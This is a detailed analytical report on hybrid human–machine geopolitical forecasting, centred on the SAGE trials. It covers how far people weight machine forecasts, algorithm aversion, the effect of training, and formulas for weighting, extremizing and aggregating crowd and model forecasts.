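The largest improvement was among skilled forecasters on questions with charts. Those who could see machine forecasts scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 for skilled forecasters in the control group. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that machine forecasts help skilled people but not average ones. This is plausible, since someone who knows a subject should be better at recognizing when a past trend is about to change.

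But the result could also reflect how widely the scores varied, if "skilled" means the best quarter of scores, as the paper's other comparisons suggest. Scores varied most in the group with machine forecasts, with a standard deviation of 1.143, compared with 0.958 for the control group. When scores vary more, the top scores tend to be better and the bottom scores worse, even if the machine forecasts gave skilled members no particular benefit.

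The standard deviations also suggest that the table describes individual forecasts, not each person's average, because averages over many questions would vary much less. The best quarter of forecasts may therefore not come from the best quarter of forecasters. An evaluator can avoid both problems by first identifying the skilled people on a separate set of questions. Abeliuk and colleagues did this in the first trial by ranking people on 126 questions that had no charts or machine forecasts, though they used the ranking mainly to study how far people moved their forecasts toward the machine's.

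### The adjustable forecast

Forecasters in the third SAGE group could choose a different type of model or change the range of past data it used. They could also enter their own mean and variance for the quantity being forecast, and the software would convert these into probabilities. In the earlier oil example, the model projected a price of $76 with a standard deviation of $4. Someone who expected a production cut to add $4 could move the mean to $80. The probabilities for the five brackets would then change from 7%, 24%, 38%, 24% and 7% to 1%, 6%, 24%, 38% and 31%. This lets a person account for one piece of news without working out five probabilities by hand.

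The team offered these controls partly to counter "algorithm aversion". Many studies have found that people tend to value advice less when it comes from software and to forgive software's mistakes less readily. Benjamin and colleagues cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), who found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it, even slightly.

People in the trial very rarely used the controls. Their group had the best mean of the three SAGE groups, but it did not do well on the questions with charts, the ones with a time-series forecast to adjust. Its advantage must therefore have come from the other questions, so the controls probably did not cause it.

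This is good evidence that offering controls isn't enough to make people use them. So few people adjusted a model that the results show little about what happens when they do. The payment scheme may partly explain why so few did, since workers earned the same each week whether they studied the model or ignored it. An analyst who has to defend a forecast to a superior might put more effort into it.

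Training had a clearer effect than any of the displays. The SAGE team randomly assigned people to take a course of about 30 minutes or read popular articles about forecasting. The course covered probability, how the models worked, and how to avoid trusting them too much or too little. People who took it were 0.56 standard deviations more accurate afterward, and an animated version worked better than a static one. The course combined general forecasting advice with advice about models, so the trial can't show which part helped.

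### Effects on individuals and on crowds

Seeing a machine forecast can also make people's answers more alike. Among the first trial's volunteers, Abeliuk and colleagues found that the average variance of forecasts was 0.073 for people who saw only charts and 0.052 for people who also saw the machine forecast. These variances correspond to standard deviations of roughly 27 and 23 percentage points.

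That matters for a crowd, because the earlier formula for averaging two forecasts on a yes/no question extends to any number of them:

score of the average forecast = average of the individual scores − 2 × variance of the forecasts

Suppose two people give 50% and 90% to an event that happens. Their scores are 0.50 and 0.02, which average 0.26, and their averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.18. Now suppose both see a machine forecast of 70% and move halfway toward it, to 60% and 80%. Their scores become 0.32 and 0.08, so seeing the machine forecast improves their average score to 0.20. It doesn't improve their averaged forecast, which is still 70% and still scores 0.18.

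Given the variances in the first trial, individual scores would have had to improve by about 0.04 just to keep the crowd's simple average from getting worse. In the second trial, by contrast, the typical individual gained very little from seeing machine forecasts, while the aggregate of people who saw them was 6% better, although that difference was not statistically significant. An evaluator should therefore score the forecast the organization will use, which is the individual's if one person oversees the machine and the aggregate if a crowd does.

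### Designing and testing a display

The trials give no strong reason to hide a machine forecast from a single overseer or to expect much benefit from showing one. The machines were about as accurate as the paid workers and less accurate than the volunteers, so people had little accuracy to gain from them. Showing a much more accurate forecast could have a much larger effect, but these trials don't reveal how large.

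The evidence for charts comes mostly from other research. Benjamin and colleagues cite studies in which charts of past data reduced random error in people's forecasts, and in which people forecast a trend more accurately from a graph than from a table. Neither trial isolated the effect of charts. In the first, the chart group did better even without charts, and in the second, every group on SAGE's platform had charts.

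The faults in the data suggest some easy precautions. A display should name its data source, give the date of the latest value, and warn the reader if the question will be resolved using a different source. With such a label on the Iraq chart, people could have seen that its figures were not OPEC's. Benjamin and colleagues found that errors in the data were hard to detect without rebuilding a series by hand. In hindsight, they would have covered fewer questions and checked the data more carefully. A designer should likewise leave a forecast off the screen when nobody has checked the data behind it.

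Abeliuk and colleagues recommend telling people how well the model is likely to do on each question, based on its data source and the question's format. This seems sensible, because a forecast of 80% deserves more attention when it comes from a model that has done well on similar questions. But neither trial tested it, so an organization that adopts the idea should treat it as an experiment.

The simplest way to run such an experiment is to have software decide at random, for each person and question, whether to show the machine forecast. The evaluator can then compare each person's scores with and without it. Because the comparison is within each person, a group that happens to contain better forecasters can't distort it, as one may have done in the first trial. Seeing the machine forecast on some questions could change how people approach the rest, so it is worth keeping a small group that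 never sees it. People should also have to answer every question they receive, on a fixed schedule, so that differences in topic and timing aren't mistaken for effects of showing the forecast.

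## How far people move toward a machine forecast

A machine forecast can improve someone's answer only if the person moves toward it. Abeliuk and colleagues studied how much weight volunteers on SAGE's platform gave the machine forecast and what made them give it more. They estimated that people in the first trial moved about a seventh of the way toward it.

### Estimating the weight

Their model treats each forecast as a weighted average:

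final forecast = α × prior view + (1 − α) × machine forecast

The prior view is what the person would have forecast without seeing the machine forecast. Its weight is α, and the machine forecast's weight is 1 − α, so α is 1 if the person ignored the machine and 0 if they copied it. The formula comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who used it in 1974 to describe how members of a group revise their opinions after hearing one another's.

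In a laboratory, an experimenter can ask for a person's prior view before showing the advice, but SAGE's users saw the machine forecast before they answered. The researchers therefore inferred the users' prior views from people who saw only a chart. They took the average and spread of the chart group's forecasts on a question over a week or more, then searched for the α that best explained the forecasts of people who had also seen the machine's.

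Suppose the chart group averages 40% with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the machine forecast is 80%. If α is 0.75, people who see the machine forecast should each move a quarter of the way toward it. Their average should rise to 50%, and their standard deviation should shrink to 15 points. The fitting procedure uses both the change in the average and the change in the standard deviation.

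The average α was 0.86, so forecasters gave the machine a weight of 14% on average. This estimate assumes that the chart group was a good stand-in for everyone else. There is reason to doubt that, because the chart group scored better than the machine-forecast group even on questions with nothing to display (see the previous section). The researchers reduced this problem but couldn't remove it by estimating prior views separately for the more and less accurate halves of the forecasters. The estimate is good evidence that people discounted the machine heavily, but much weaker evidence of exactly how much.

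Very different habits can also produce the same average. An average weight of 14% could mean that everyone moves 14% of the way toward the machine forecast, or that one person in seven copies it and the rest ignore it. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) reanalyzed three sets of advice experiments and found that in each set some people kept their answer, some adopted the advice fully and some compromised. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) combined 49 such studies with more than 100,000 observations. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

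The spread of forecasts in the first trial suggests that compromise was common there too. If everyone moves 14% of the way toward the machine forecast, the variance should fall by 26%. If one person in seven copies the machine and the others ignore it, the variance should fall by at most 14%. It actually fell by 29%, although a difference between the two groups could have caused some of that.

### When people gave the machine more weight

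Abeliuk and colleagues then used regressions on 526 estimates of α to see what changed it. With the other factors at their averages, α was about 0.85 for the more skilled half of forecasters and 0.93 for the less skilled half. The skilled people, who had less need of help, gave the machine about twice as much weight. (These values apply when the machine did not support the answer people already favored, which is probably why their midpoint is above 0.86.)

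| Factor | Change in the weight on the machine |
|---|---|
| Machine more helpful, skilled half | +4.6 points |
| Machine more helpful, less skilled half | +1.5 points (not significant) |
| Machine supports the favored answer, skilled half | +4.4 points (weak evidence) |
| Machine supports the favored answer, less skilled half | +7.6 points |
| Machine further from people's prior view | +6.0 points |
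| Machine has a better track record | +2.1 points |
| Question harder for people | −2.1 points (weak evidence) |

Except for the two rows about the favored answer, which compare yes with no, each row gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation change.

"Helpful" here means the machine beat a large share of the chart group on that question at that time. Forecasters couldn't look this up while the question was open, so they had to judge it for themselves. When the machine was one standard deviation more helpful than average, skilled people raised the weight they gave it from about 15% to 20%, while less skilled people barely responded.

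This may show good judgment about when to trust a model, but better information could also explain it. Anyone who moves toward the truth also moves toward a machine forecast that happens to be right. If the skilled people in the machine-forecast group were slightly better informed than those in the chart group, they would appear to trust the machine most when it was right, even if they never looked at it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether recognizing a helpful model makes people accurate or whether engaged, accurate people are better at recognizing one.

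The researchers counted a machine forecast as supporting a person's answer if it was at least as close to certainty in that answer as the person's own forecast. For someone at 60% for "yes", a machine forecast of 80% counts as support, but forecasts of 55% or 30% do not. Less skilled people gave the machine forecast about twice as much weight when it supported their answer, 15% compared with 7% when it did not. This is a bad habit in an overseer, who is useful mainly for noticing when the machine is wrong.

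This confirmation bias did little damage in this trial. When the researchers simulated people being more or less prone to it, accuracy changed only slightly. When a good forecast supports someone's view, that person is already close to the right answer and has little to gain. The harm came from poor forecasts that pushed people further into a mistake.

The effect of the gap between a person's forecast and the machine's is less certain. It is hard to measure how much weight someone gives to a forecast that nearly matches their own, since even moving fully from 50% to a machine's 52% is a change of only two points. In one experiment that Himmelstein and Budescu reanalyzed, people estimated distances between European capitals and discounted advice that was either very close to their own estimate or very far from it.

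A better track record had a real but small effect, even though people could watch questions resolve for months. The paper contradicts itself on difficulty. Its discussion states that people used the machine when the task was hard, but its regressions show slightly less use on harder questions.

Together, these factors explained only about 17% of the variation in α. Some of the rest is surely noise, because an estimate could rest on as few as four forecasts from each group. But with so much unexplained, an organization can't use these results to predict how much weight its own staff will give a machine on a particular question, and would have to measure it.

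### When discounting costs accuracy

Suppose a person's prior view is 40%, the machine says 80%, and the person gives the machine a weight of 0.14, the average from the first trial. The final forecast is 0.86 × 0.40 + 0.14 × 0.80 = 0.456. The table compares this forecast with the person's prior view, the machine's forecast and an equal average of the two. The last three columns show the average score over many such questions, depending on how often the event happens.

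| Forecast | Event happens | Event does not | Happens 80% of the time | 60% of the time | 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior view, 40% | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Blend, 45.6% | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Equal average, 60% | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Machine, 80% | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

If the machine's 80% is correct, discounting it worsens the score from 0.32 for the machine alone to 0.56 for the blend (lower is better). The machine would score 0.80 if the person's 40% were correct, and discounting it protects against that. The blend beats the equal average whenever such events happen less than about 53% of the time.

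For one question in the trial, forecasters had to predict the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar on June 29, 2018. At first, people who had only a chart made similar forecasts to those who could see the machine forecast. As the date approached, the chart-only group moved toward the correct bracket, while the other group stayed closer to the machine forecast.

Abeliuk and colleagues simulated giving the machine forecast different weights. More weight improved accuracy on questions where the machine beat more than half of the chart group and reduced it on the others, and the losses were larger than the gains. They concluded that people were right to rely heavily on their own views unless they had strong reason to expect the machine to do better, because people and machines were about equally accurate in this setting.

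The conclusion seems right for these volunteers, but equal accuracy is not enough to justify it. In the 60% column, the person and the machine are equally good, and the equal average beats both of them and the blend. The formula for averaging two yes/no forecasts extends to unequal weights:

score of the blend = α × score of prior + (1 − α) × score of machine − 2α(1 − α)(prior − machine)²

The last term is the benefit of combining, and it is largest when α is 0.5. If the two sources have the same average score, an equal split is therefore best, and a 14% weight yields about half the available benefit.

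The volunteers had a better reason to discount the machine, since they were more accurate. On the 49 questions where Beger and Ward could compare them, the chart group averaged 0.23 and the machine 0.39 (lower scores are better). Given that gap, a 14% weight on the machine would be best if the two forecasts typically differed by about 33 percentage points. The calculation is rough because many of the questions had more than two options, but it suggests that the volunteers' weight was about right.

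The same habit would hurt accuracy if the machine were the better forecaster. If the two scores were reversed, with people at 0.39 and the machine at 0.23, a person who still gave the machine's forecast 14% weight would score about 0.34. Giving it 86% would lower the score to about 0.23. The researchers warn that their results apply only where models and people perform about as they did in this trial.

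### Confidence in oneself and distrust of the machine

An α close to 1 can mean that a person is very sure of their own view or that they have little confidence in the machine, and Abeliuk and colleagues could not separate the two. It can also mean that the person never looked at the machine forecast, which SAGE displayed without encouraging anyone to use it. Feedback needs to match the cause, so a person who overrates their own judgment needs to see their own record, while one who underrates the machine needs to see its record.

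Laboratory experiments can separate these causes more easily. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well business students had performed, or how US states ranked by departing airline passengers. A statistical model given the same information did better in all five experiments. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task and 90–97% larger on the airline task. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own, would determine their bonus.

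Before choosing which to bet on, participants saw the past results of the model, the person, both or neither. Those who saw the model's results were less likely to bet on it. This held even among those who saw both sets of results, 83% of whom saw the model do better. SAGE's adjustable forecasts were partly meant to counter this "algorithm aversion".

Participants also rated their confidence in the model and in the human forecaster separately. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing themselves make larger errors than the model did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. People in this experiment avoided the model because they distrusted it. In another experiment, participants who could earn money for rougher guesses were less likely to bet on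 the model because they were more confident in themselves. Their confidence in the model was the same as other participants'.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise. Someone who guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 150 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes to 155 has moved 5 of the 13 pounds, a weight on the advice of 0.38. Everyone received the same number, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The average weight was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. For predictions of song rankings, the weights were 0.37 and 0.21. The team also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of a third experiment, on romantic attraction, and they wrongly expected people to prefer human advice.

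The two sets of findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues studied people who had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and such people did not avoid the model in the earlier experiments either. People's choices also depended on whose estimate the algorithm was compared with. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, 88% of participants chose an algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups, so the difference came from people's regard for their own judgment.

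Both papers leave open how people respond when they revise forecasts over a long period, as SAGE's users did. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, note that feedback on results had turned people against algorithms in some earlier studies and toward them in studies of time series. They attribute the conflict to a difference in method, since the first group of studies asked people to choose a forecaster and the second let them revise their forecasts after advice. When they asked people to choose between forecasts of a time series, the conflict disappeared. Showing people how accurate each source had been could also cancel the effect of feedback. This supports showing a track record next to a machine forecast, so that people don't judge the machine by one memorable error.

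Experience can also mislead people into favoring the machine. In the first of five studies in *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions*, experienced participants tended to recommend the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. The time-series models in the second trial had a similar weakness, since a few very bad forecasts lowered their otherwise good scores. A user who judges such a model by how often its forecasts are better could easily trust it too much.

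Larger reviews find no general rule that people dislike machine advice. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion among consumers (Cohen's *d* of −0.21). They think this aversion depends strongly on context and often results from how researchers study it. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't need tailoring to an individual. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the evidence, from more than 160 studies, people tend to prefer AI for sales forecasting. Forecasts of world events don't need tailoring either, so if this account is right, people's trust in them should depend mostly on how capable they think the machine is.

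### Professionals and advice

One experiment by Logg and colleagues is especially relevant to oversight because 70 of its participants worked in US national security. They and 301 online workers estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and forecast whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack that year, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The advice for the forecasts came from a public forecasting tournament, and the label was again either "algorithm" or "forecasters".

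The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. The online workers gave more weight to the algorithm, and with its advice they were more accurate than the professionals. When the advice was labeled as human, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The evidence that professionals discount advice is stronger than the evidence that doing so made them less accurate. The accuracy result depends on how three events turned out, and the advice was bad on one of them. It gave the cyber sanctions a 12% chance, but they came two days before the deadline, so anyone who followed the advice exactly would have scored 1.55. The two groups also differed in many ways besides expertise. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that experienced staff will use a good machine forecast just because they have one. In SAGE's trial, more skilled forecasters put more weight on the machine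 forecast, but skill there meant measured accuracy, not professional experience.

### What people prefer and what they use

*Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) reports two IARPA-funded studies of geopolitical forecasting in which people's stated preferences did not affect how far they moved when they received advice. People said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second study, they preferred a combination of both to either one alone. They responded mainly to the numbers, including how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident it was by comparison. Asking staff which kind of advice they prefer may therefore not tell an organization how much they will rely on a machine.

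A satisfaction survey is therefore a poor measure of reliance. It is better to record a person's forecast before and after they see the machine's, then calculate how much weight they gave it. This also shows how often people don't change their forecasts at all. *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) reports that people in three earlier studies revised their forecasts only about half the time, even though the advice would have improved accuracy on average.

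In those studies, people mostly received advice whether they wanted it or not. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) describes two experiments in which participants had to ask for it. They usually chose a hybrid adviser when one was available. But they revised their forecasts the same way whichever adviser they chose, and having the hybrid available did not make them more accurate. Describing a system as "human and AI together" may make it more popular without improving anyone's forecasts.

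Charging for advice had a clearer effect. People asked for it more selectively and gained more accuracy from each request. This doesn't show that charging improves accuracy overall, because people who save their requests for hard questions can lose accuracy on the questions where they don't ask. An overseer who must look at every machine forecast may benefit more from having to make some effort before seeing it, such as writing down an initial view. Abeliuk and colleagues similarly suggest that a forecasting system should encourage or even require people to do thorough research first.

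### Training people to weigh models

The second trial used the 30-minute course described in the previous section to try to directly improve how people weighed a model's forecast against their own knowledge. The course, which the SAGE team called HABIT, used a cartoon story to teach people how to combine the two. People took it once, in their second active week, and could return to it later.

Benjamin and colleagues checked that the trained group was not more accurate at the start. Its later advantage of 0.56 standard deviations would put the average trained person ahead of about 71% of untrained people if scores followed a bell curve. That is a large effect for half an hour of teaching. Random assignment makes it more credible than most of the trial's findings about individuals.

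The published result does not include α, however, so it doesn't show whether trained people weighed the models differently. Effort could also have contributed, since people who saw the more effective animated version made slightly more forecasts per question and attempted about 5% more questions than those who saw the static one.

The trial's design would allow a check of how the course worked. If it taught people how to weigh a model, it should have helped users who could see machine forecasts more than those who could see only charts, mainly on questions where a machine forecast was available. If it helped both groups equally, most of the benefit probably came from the general lessons about probability. An organization that trains its own overseers could run the same comparison. It should include some machine forecasts known to be poor, because a course that only teaches people to move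 closer to the machine would raise their scores when the machine is good but lower them when it is bad.

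## Weighting people and machines in one forecast

People on SAGE's platform chose how much weight to give the machine, and the SAGE team had to make the same choice for the crowd as a whole. As Benjamin and colleagues describe it, the formula behind the team's best official result is simple enough to calculate by hand.

### SAGE's formula

On any given day, the software first discarded all but the most recent 40% of the forecasts on a question, then gave the older ones among those left exponentially less weight. If the weight halved every week, for example, a forecast from three weeks ago would count an eighth as much as one from today.

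Each person then received a weight, which was higher if they had an accurate record, updated often and in small steps, or wrote long reasons that cited sources and contained numbers. Written reasons are useful early on because they are available before anyone has a record. They would probably be a worse signal now that a language model can write long, well-sourced ones in seconds.

The paper doesn't give the exact weights, but *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) uses a similar procedure on data from the Good Judgment Project. Martin rates each person's accuracy and updating frequency from 0.1 to 1 and multiplies the two ratings to get a weight. Suppose one person forecasts 80% and is rated 1.0 for accuracy and 0.5 for updating, while another forecasts 40% and is rated 0.2 and 0.5. Their weights are 0.5 and 0.1, so the weighted average is 73%, compared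 with a simple average of 60%.

In SAGE's best slot, the weights became more unequal during the season, as people's records grew longer. One way to make weights more unequal is to raise each one to a power. Squaring the two weights in the example would move the average from 73% to 78%.

The software then recalibrated the forecasts. Individuals tend to be overconfident, so it moved their forecasts toward the middle. It then moved the aggregate away from the middle. Together, the two adjustments made the result only slightly more extreme than it would have been without them.

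Finally, the software added the machine forecast, weighted according to the past performance of the model that produced it. The team at first set the machine's weight relative to the whole crowd's, for example at a quarter of the crowd's weight. In the last season, most slots instead counted the machine as equal to a certain number of average forecasters.

### A machine worth eight people

In the best slot, a machine forecast counted as eight average forecasters on time-series questions. It counted as four on other questions, where the models were less sophisticated. If *n* people of average skill have made recent forecasts on a time-series question, then

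machine's share = 8/(8 + *n*)

The table shows the machine's share under both versions of the rule, and the combined forecast if the people's average forecast is 60% and the machine's is 90%.

| People | Machine's share, counted as eight | Combined forecast | Machine's share, counted as four | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 87% | 80% | 84% |
| 2 | 80% | 84% | 67% | 80% |
| 8 | 50% | 75% | 33% | 70% |
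| 20 | 29% | 69% | 17% | 65% |
| 100 | 7% | 62% | 4% | 61% |

The people's influence therefore depends on how many of them take part. With two people, the machine almost determines the forecast, and with a hundred it has little effect, although neither the machine's accuracy nor the typical person's has changed. The team's earlier rule, which gave the machine a quarter of the crowd's weight, would give 66% in every row.

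The machine's share also rises as human forecasts get older. When ten people have fresh forecasts, the machine gets 44% of the weight. If the weight of each human forecast has decayed to a quarter of its original value, the ten count as two and a half people, and the machine's share rises to 76%. This is sensible because a model can produce a new forecast every day and people often don't.

In the second trial, the machine's share was probably small on most questions. SAGE's best slot also used the control group's forecasts, and the two groups together made about 384 forecasts on a typical question. By the end, the most recent 40% would be about 154 forecasts. If each of those counted as one average forecaster, the machine's share would be 5%. Decay would raise that figure somewhat, but the small share helps explain why adding the machine at this stage changed the score so little.

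However, the formula's share understates the machine's influence, because many of the people had already seen its forecast. Suppose 20 people have each moved 14% of the way toward the machine's forecast, the average Abeliuk and colleagues estimated for the first trial. The machine then has 29% of the weight directly and 14% of the remaining 71% through the people, or 39% in all. A team that shows people the machine forecast and then adds it again should account for its influence on them when choosing the forecast's own weight.

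### Extremizing the result

Martin extremizes an aggregate probability *p* with a standard formula:

extremized forecast = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

This raises the odds to the power *a*. An exponent above 1 moves the forecast away from 50%, and one below 1 moves it closer. With 20 people at 60% and a machine at 90%, the combined forecast is 68.6%, or odds of 2.18 to 1. Martin's exponent of 1.5 increases the odds to 3.22 to 1, or 76%.

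The exponent here is only illustrative, since SAGE's best slot extremized lightly even at the end of the season. At the start, it made the aggregate less extreme. An exponent of 0.8, for instance, would reduce 69% to 65%.

The order of the steps also changes the result. Extremizing the people's 60% first gives 65%, and adding the machine's forecast then brings it to 72% instead of 76%. Benjamin and colleagues describe recalibration as part of combining the human forecasts, so 72% is probably closer to what their procedure would produce. An exponent that works well in one order may be wrong in the other.

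Extremizing assumes that the average forecast is too cautious. Moving it from 69% to 76% improves the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.11 if the event happens and worsens it from 0.94 to 1.16 if it doesn't. The change improves the average score only if such events happen more than about 72% of the time.

Extremizing, which moves a combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, is likely to help when the forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. But 20 people who say 60% after reading the same article have only one reason between them. People who have seen the same machine forecast also share evidence, so a hybrid probably needs less extremizing than a crowd without a machine. This may be one reason SAGE's mild extremizing worked well, though the team didn't test that explanation.

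### When averaging cancels errors

Averaging people with a machine helps most when they make different mistakes. To see how much, let *e*ₚ and *e*ₘ be the errors of the people's forecast and the machine's. An error here is the distance, up or down, from the probability that someone with all the available evidence would give. The error of a simple average is (*e*ₚ + *e*ₘ)/2, and its square is

(*e*ₚ² + *e*ₘ² + 2*e*ₚ*e*ₘ)/4

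If neither source is too high or too low on average, then over many questions this becomes

error variance of the average = (σₚ² + σₘ² + 2ρσₚσₘ)/4

Here σₚ and σₘ are the standard deviations of the two errors, and ρ is the correlation between them. If both sources are equally accurate, with standard deviation σ, the formula simplifies to σ²(1 + ρ)/2. With uncorrelated errors, averaging halves the error variance. A correlation of 0.3 leaves 65% of the variance, 0.9 leaves 95%, and 1 leaves all of it.

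The formula assumes that errors go in both directions. If both sources make the same mistake, averaging can't fix it, and only new information would help. Suppose people give a treaty a 70% chance of being signed and the machine gives it 80%, but neither forecast reflects the news that one government has withdrawn, which makes the real chance 10%. Every weighted average of the two lies between 70% and 80%. Extremizing increases the error, since an exponent of 1.5 turns 75% into 84%.

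The 0.3 correlation between the machine's scores and the crowd's can't go into this formula, because a score doesn't show whether a forecast was too high or too low. If one forecast of an oil price is too high and the other too low, both could score badly, yet averaging them would help a great deal. A team should calculate ρ from questions about quantities, where it can see which way each forecast missed.

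The same algebra shows whether the weaker of two sources deserves any weight. People improve the average only if ρ is less than σₘ/σₚ. For example, if the machine's errors are typically half as large as people's and the correlation is above 0.5, giving people any positive weight makes the forecast worse. Even fairly accurate people therefore help only if their errors differ enough from the machine's.

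The eight-person rule is right if all the errors are independent, people's errors are equally large, and the machine has an eighth of one person's error variance. The average of *n* people then has 1/*n* of one person's error variance. The best weights for independent sources are inversely proportional to their error variances, so the people and the machine should be weighted *n* to 8.

But people read much of the same news, so their errors are not independent. If the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, then *n* people are worth only

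*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 people are worth 3.0 independent people and 100 people are worth 3.3. Under SAGE's rule, going from 20 people to 100 cuts the machine's share from 29% to 7%, even though the larger crowd is hardly any better.

The SAGE team set its initial machine weights by backcasting, so they presumably suited the crowds it had at the time. An organization with a much larger or smaller group should not copy the weight of eight. It could cap how many people the formula counts, or estimate the machine's weight separately for different group sizes. It would also need a new estimate for a modern machine, because that weight was for simple time-series models and the system in *AIA Forecaster* forecasts about as well as superforecasters.

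### Simple rules and learned weights

The SAGE team also tried more complex ways of combining forecasts. Some used several machine models at once, and others used machine learning on features such as the wording of the questions and of the reasons people gave. Most did worse than the simple formula. Benjamin and colleagues think the main cause was too little training data, since few questions had resolved early in the season. The team also had to retrain the complex methods whenever the organizers introduced new data sources.

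A rough calculation shows that it takes many questions to tell forecasters apart by their records. Suppose one forecaster's true average score is 0.05 better than another's, and each person's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions. The worse forecaster would still have the better record about 30% of the time after 20 independent questions each, and about 5% of the time after 200. A method that estimates a separate weight for every combination of person and topic has even less data for each weight, so its weights can easily reflect luck rather than skill.

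Martin used 694,442 forecasts on 303 yes/no questions from the Good Judgment Project and also found that a simple rule, the weighted, extremized average, did best. It scored 0.985 on AUC, the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that didn't. The best Bayesian network, which models how variables depend on one another, scored 0.940, and the best logistic regression scored 0.839.

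This comparison is weaker than it looks because the competing models received individual forecasts and each one's distance from the aggregate, but not the aggregate itself. The networks also had to group these numbers into a few broad categories, which lost information. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so extremizing them all with the same exponent can't change it, and the high score is no evidence that 1.5 was the right exponent.

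The main exception to the success of simple rules came from the SAGE team. *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2020) adapts "attention", the technique language models use to calculate how much each word in a text should affect the result. Attention usually gives the last item in a sequence special influence, which suits a sentence but not a list of forecasts, because the last person to answer may know no more than the others.

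An "anchor", a numerical summary of the question's text, replaces the last item. The network compares the anchor with a description of each forecast, including who made it, and uses the match to set the forecast's weight. The same person's forecasts can therefore get a large weight on questions about interest rates and a small one on questions about elections.

They tested the network on 98,258 forecasts by 2,240 people, along with forecasts from three time-series models, on 375 questions.

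| Method | Average Brier score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Average that favors recent forecasts | 0.321 | 0.249 |
| The same, extremized | 0.319 | 0.212 |
| The same, with weights for past accuracy | 0.304 | 0.192 |
| Anchor attention | 0.251 | 0.173 |

The network's average score was 17% better than the best simple rule's, and the difference was statistically significant (one-sided *p* = 0.0071). The average improved by 0.053, the median by 0.019, and the 25th and 75th percentiles by less than 0.04, so much of the gain probably came from avoiding very bad forecasts.

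But the researchers ran this test after the fact. They split the questions into five groups, trained the network on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. They don't describe grouping the questions by date, so the network may have learned from questions that resolved after the one it was forecasting. It could have learned which people would turn out to be accurate, or used a September gold-price question to help forecast one from August. The simple rules could learn from the same later results, but a flexible network can use them in more ways. In the live 2019 season, the best official slot used the simple formula.

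An additional experiment by Huang and colleagues is more useful for judging hybrids, because they scored people, machines and the two combined on the same questions. People alone scored 0.297, machines alone 0.318 and the combination 0.290, where lower is better. The combination was only 2% better than people alone, and some of those people had probably seen machine forecasts.

When the researchers hid who had made each forecast, the combination scored 0.303, the same as people alone. The machine forecasts helped only when the network's input identified them as machine forecasts. So even a very simple system should record who or what produced each forecast.

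### Finding skilled forecasters early

Weights based on past accuracy can't help until forecasters have a record. Himmelstein and colleagues studied how soon such weights became useful in both trials. Before anyone had a record, the best information came from tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. Together with age, gender and education, these tests explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between people in the first trial and 11% in the second. Tests of reasoning with numbers predicted accuracy in both trials, while education did so only in the first.

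Past performance became the better guide once about 20 questions had resolved. In the first trial, the best performance measure was initially the number of forecasts a person had made, which partly reflects how often they updated. After about 40 questions had resolved, accuracy was the best measure. Among the paid workers in the second trial, whose activity varied less, past accuracy was the best measure from the start.

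A fair record also has to allow for the advantage of forecasting close to the deadline. The researchers found that two methods that adjusted for timing predicted individuals' later accuracy better than a simple average of past accuracy did. The more elaborate method came from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate ability from questions of unequal difficulty.

These differences mattered much less once the researchers used the estimates to weight a crowd.

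| Weights based on | First trial, 64 questions | Second trial, 98 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all equal) | 0.271 | 0.339 |
| Tests only | 0.239 | 0.331 |
| Simple record | 0.251 | 0.323 |
| Item response record | 0.238 | 0.324 |
| Tests and item response record | 0.236 | 0.325 |

Weighting by skill improved the Brier score by up to 13% in the first trial and 5% in the second. Any reasonable measure of skill produced nearly all of that gain. In the first trial, the tests alone produced most of it, although the researchers used resolved questions to set each test's weight. For the second trial, they cut the tests from 106 items to 36 with little loss of predictive power. An organization could therefore start with a short test of numerical reasoning and switch to a simple accuracy record after a few dozen questions.

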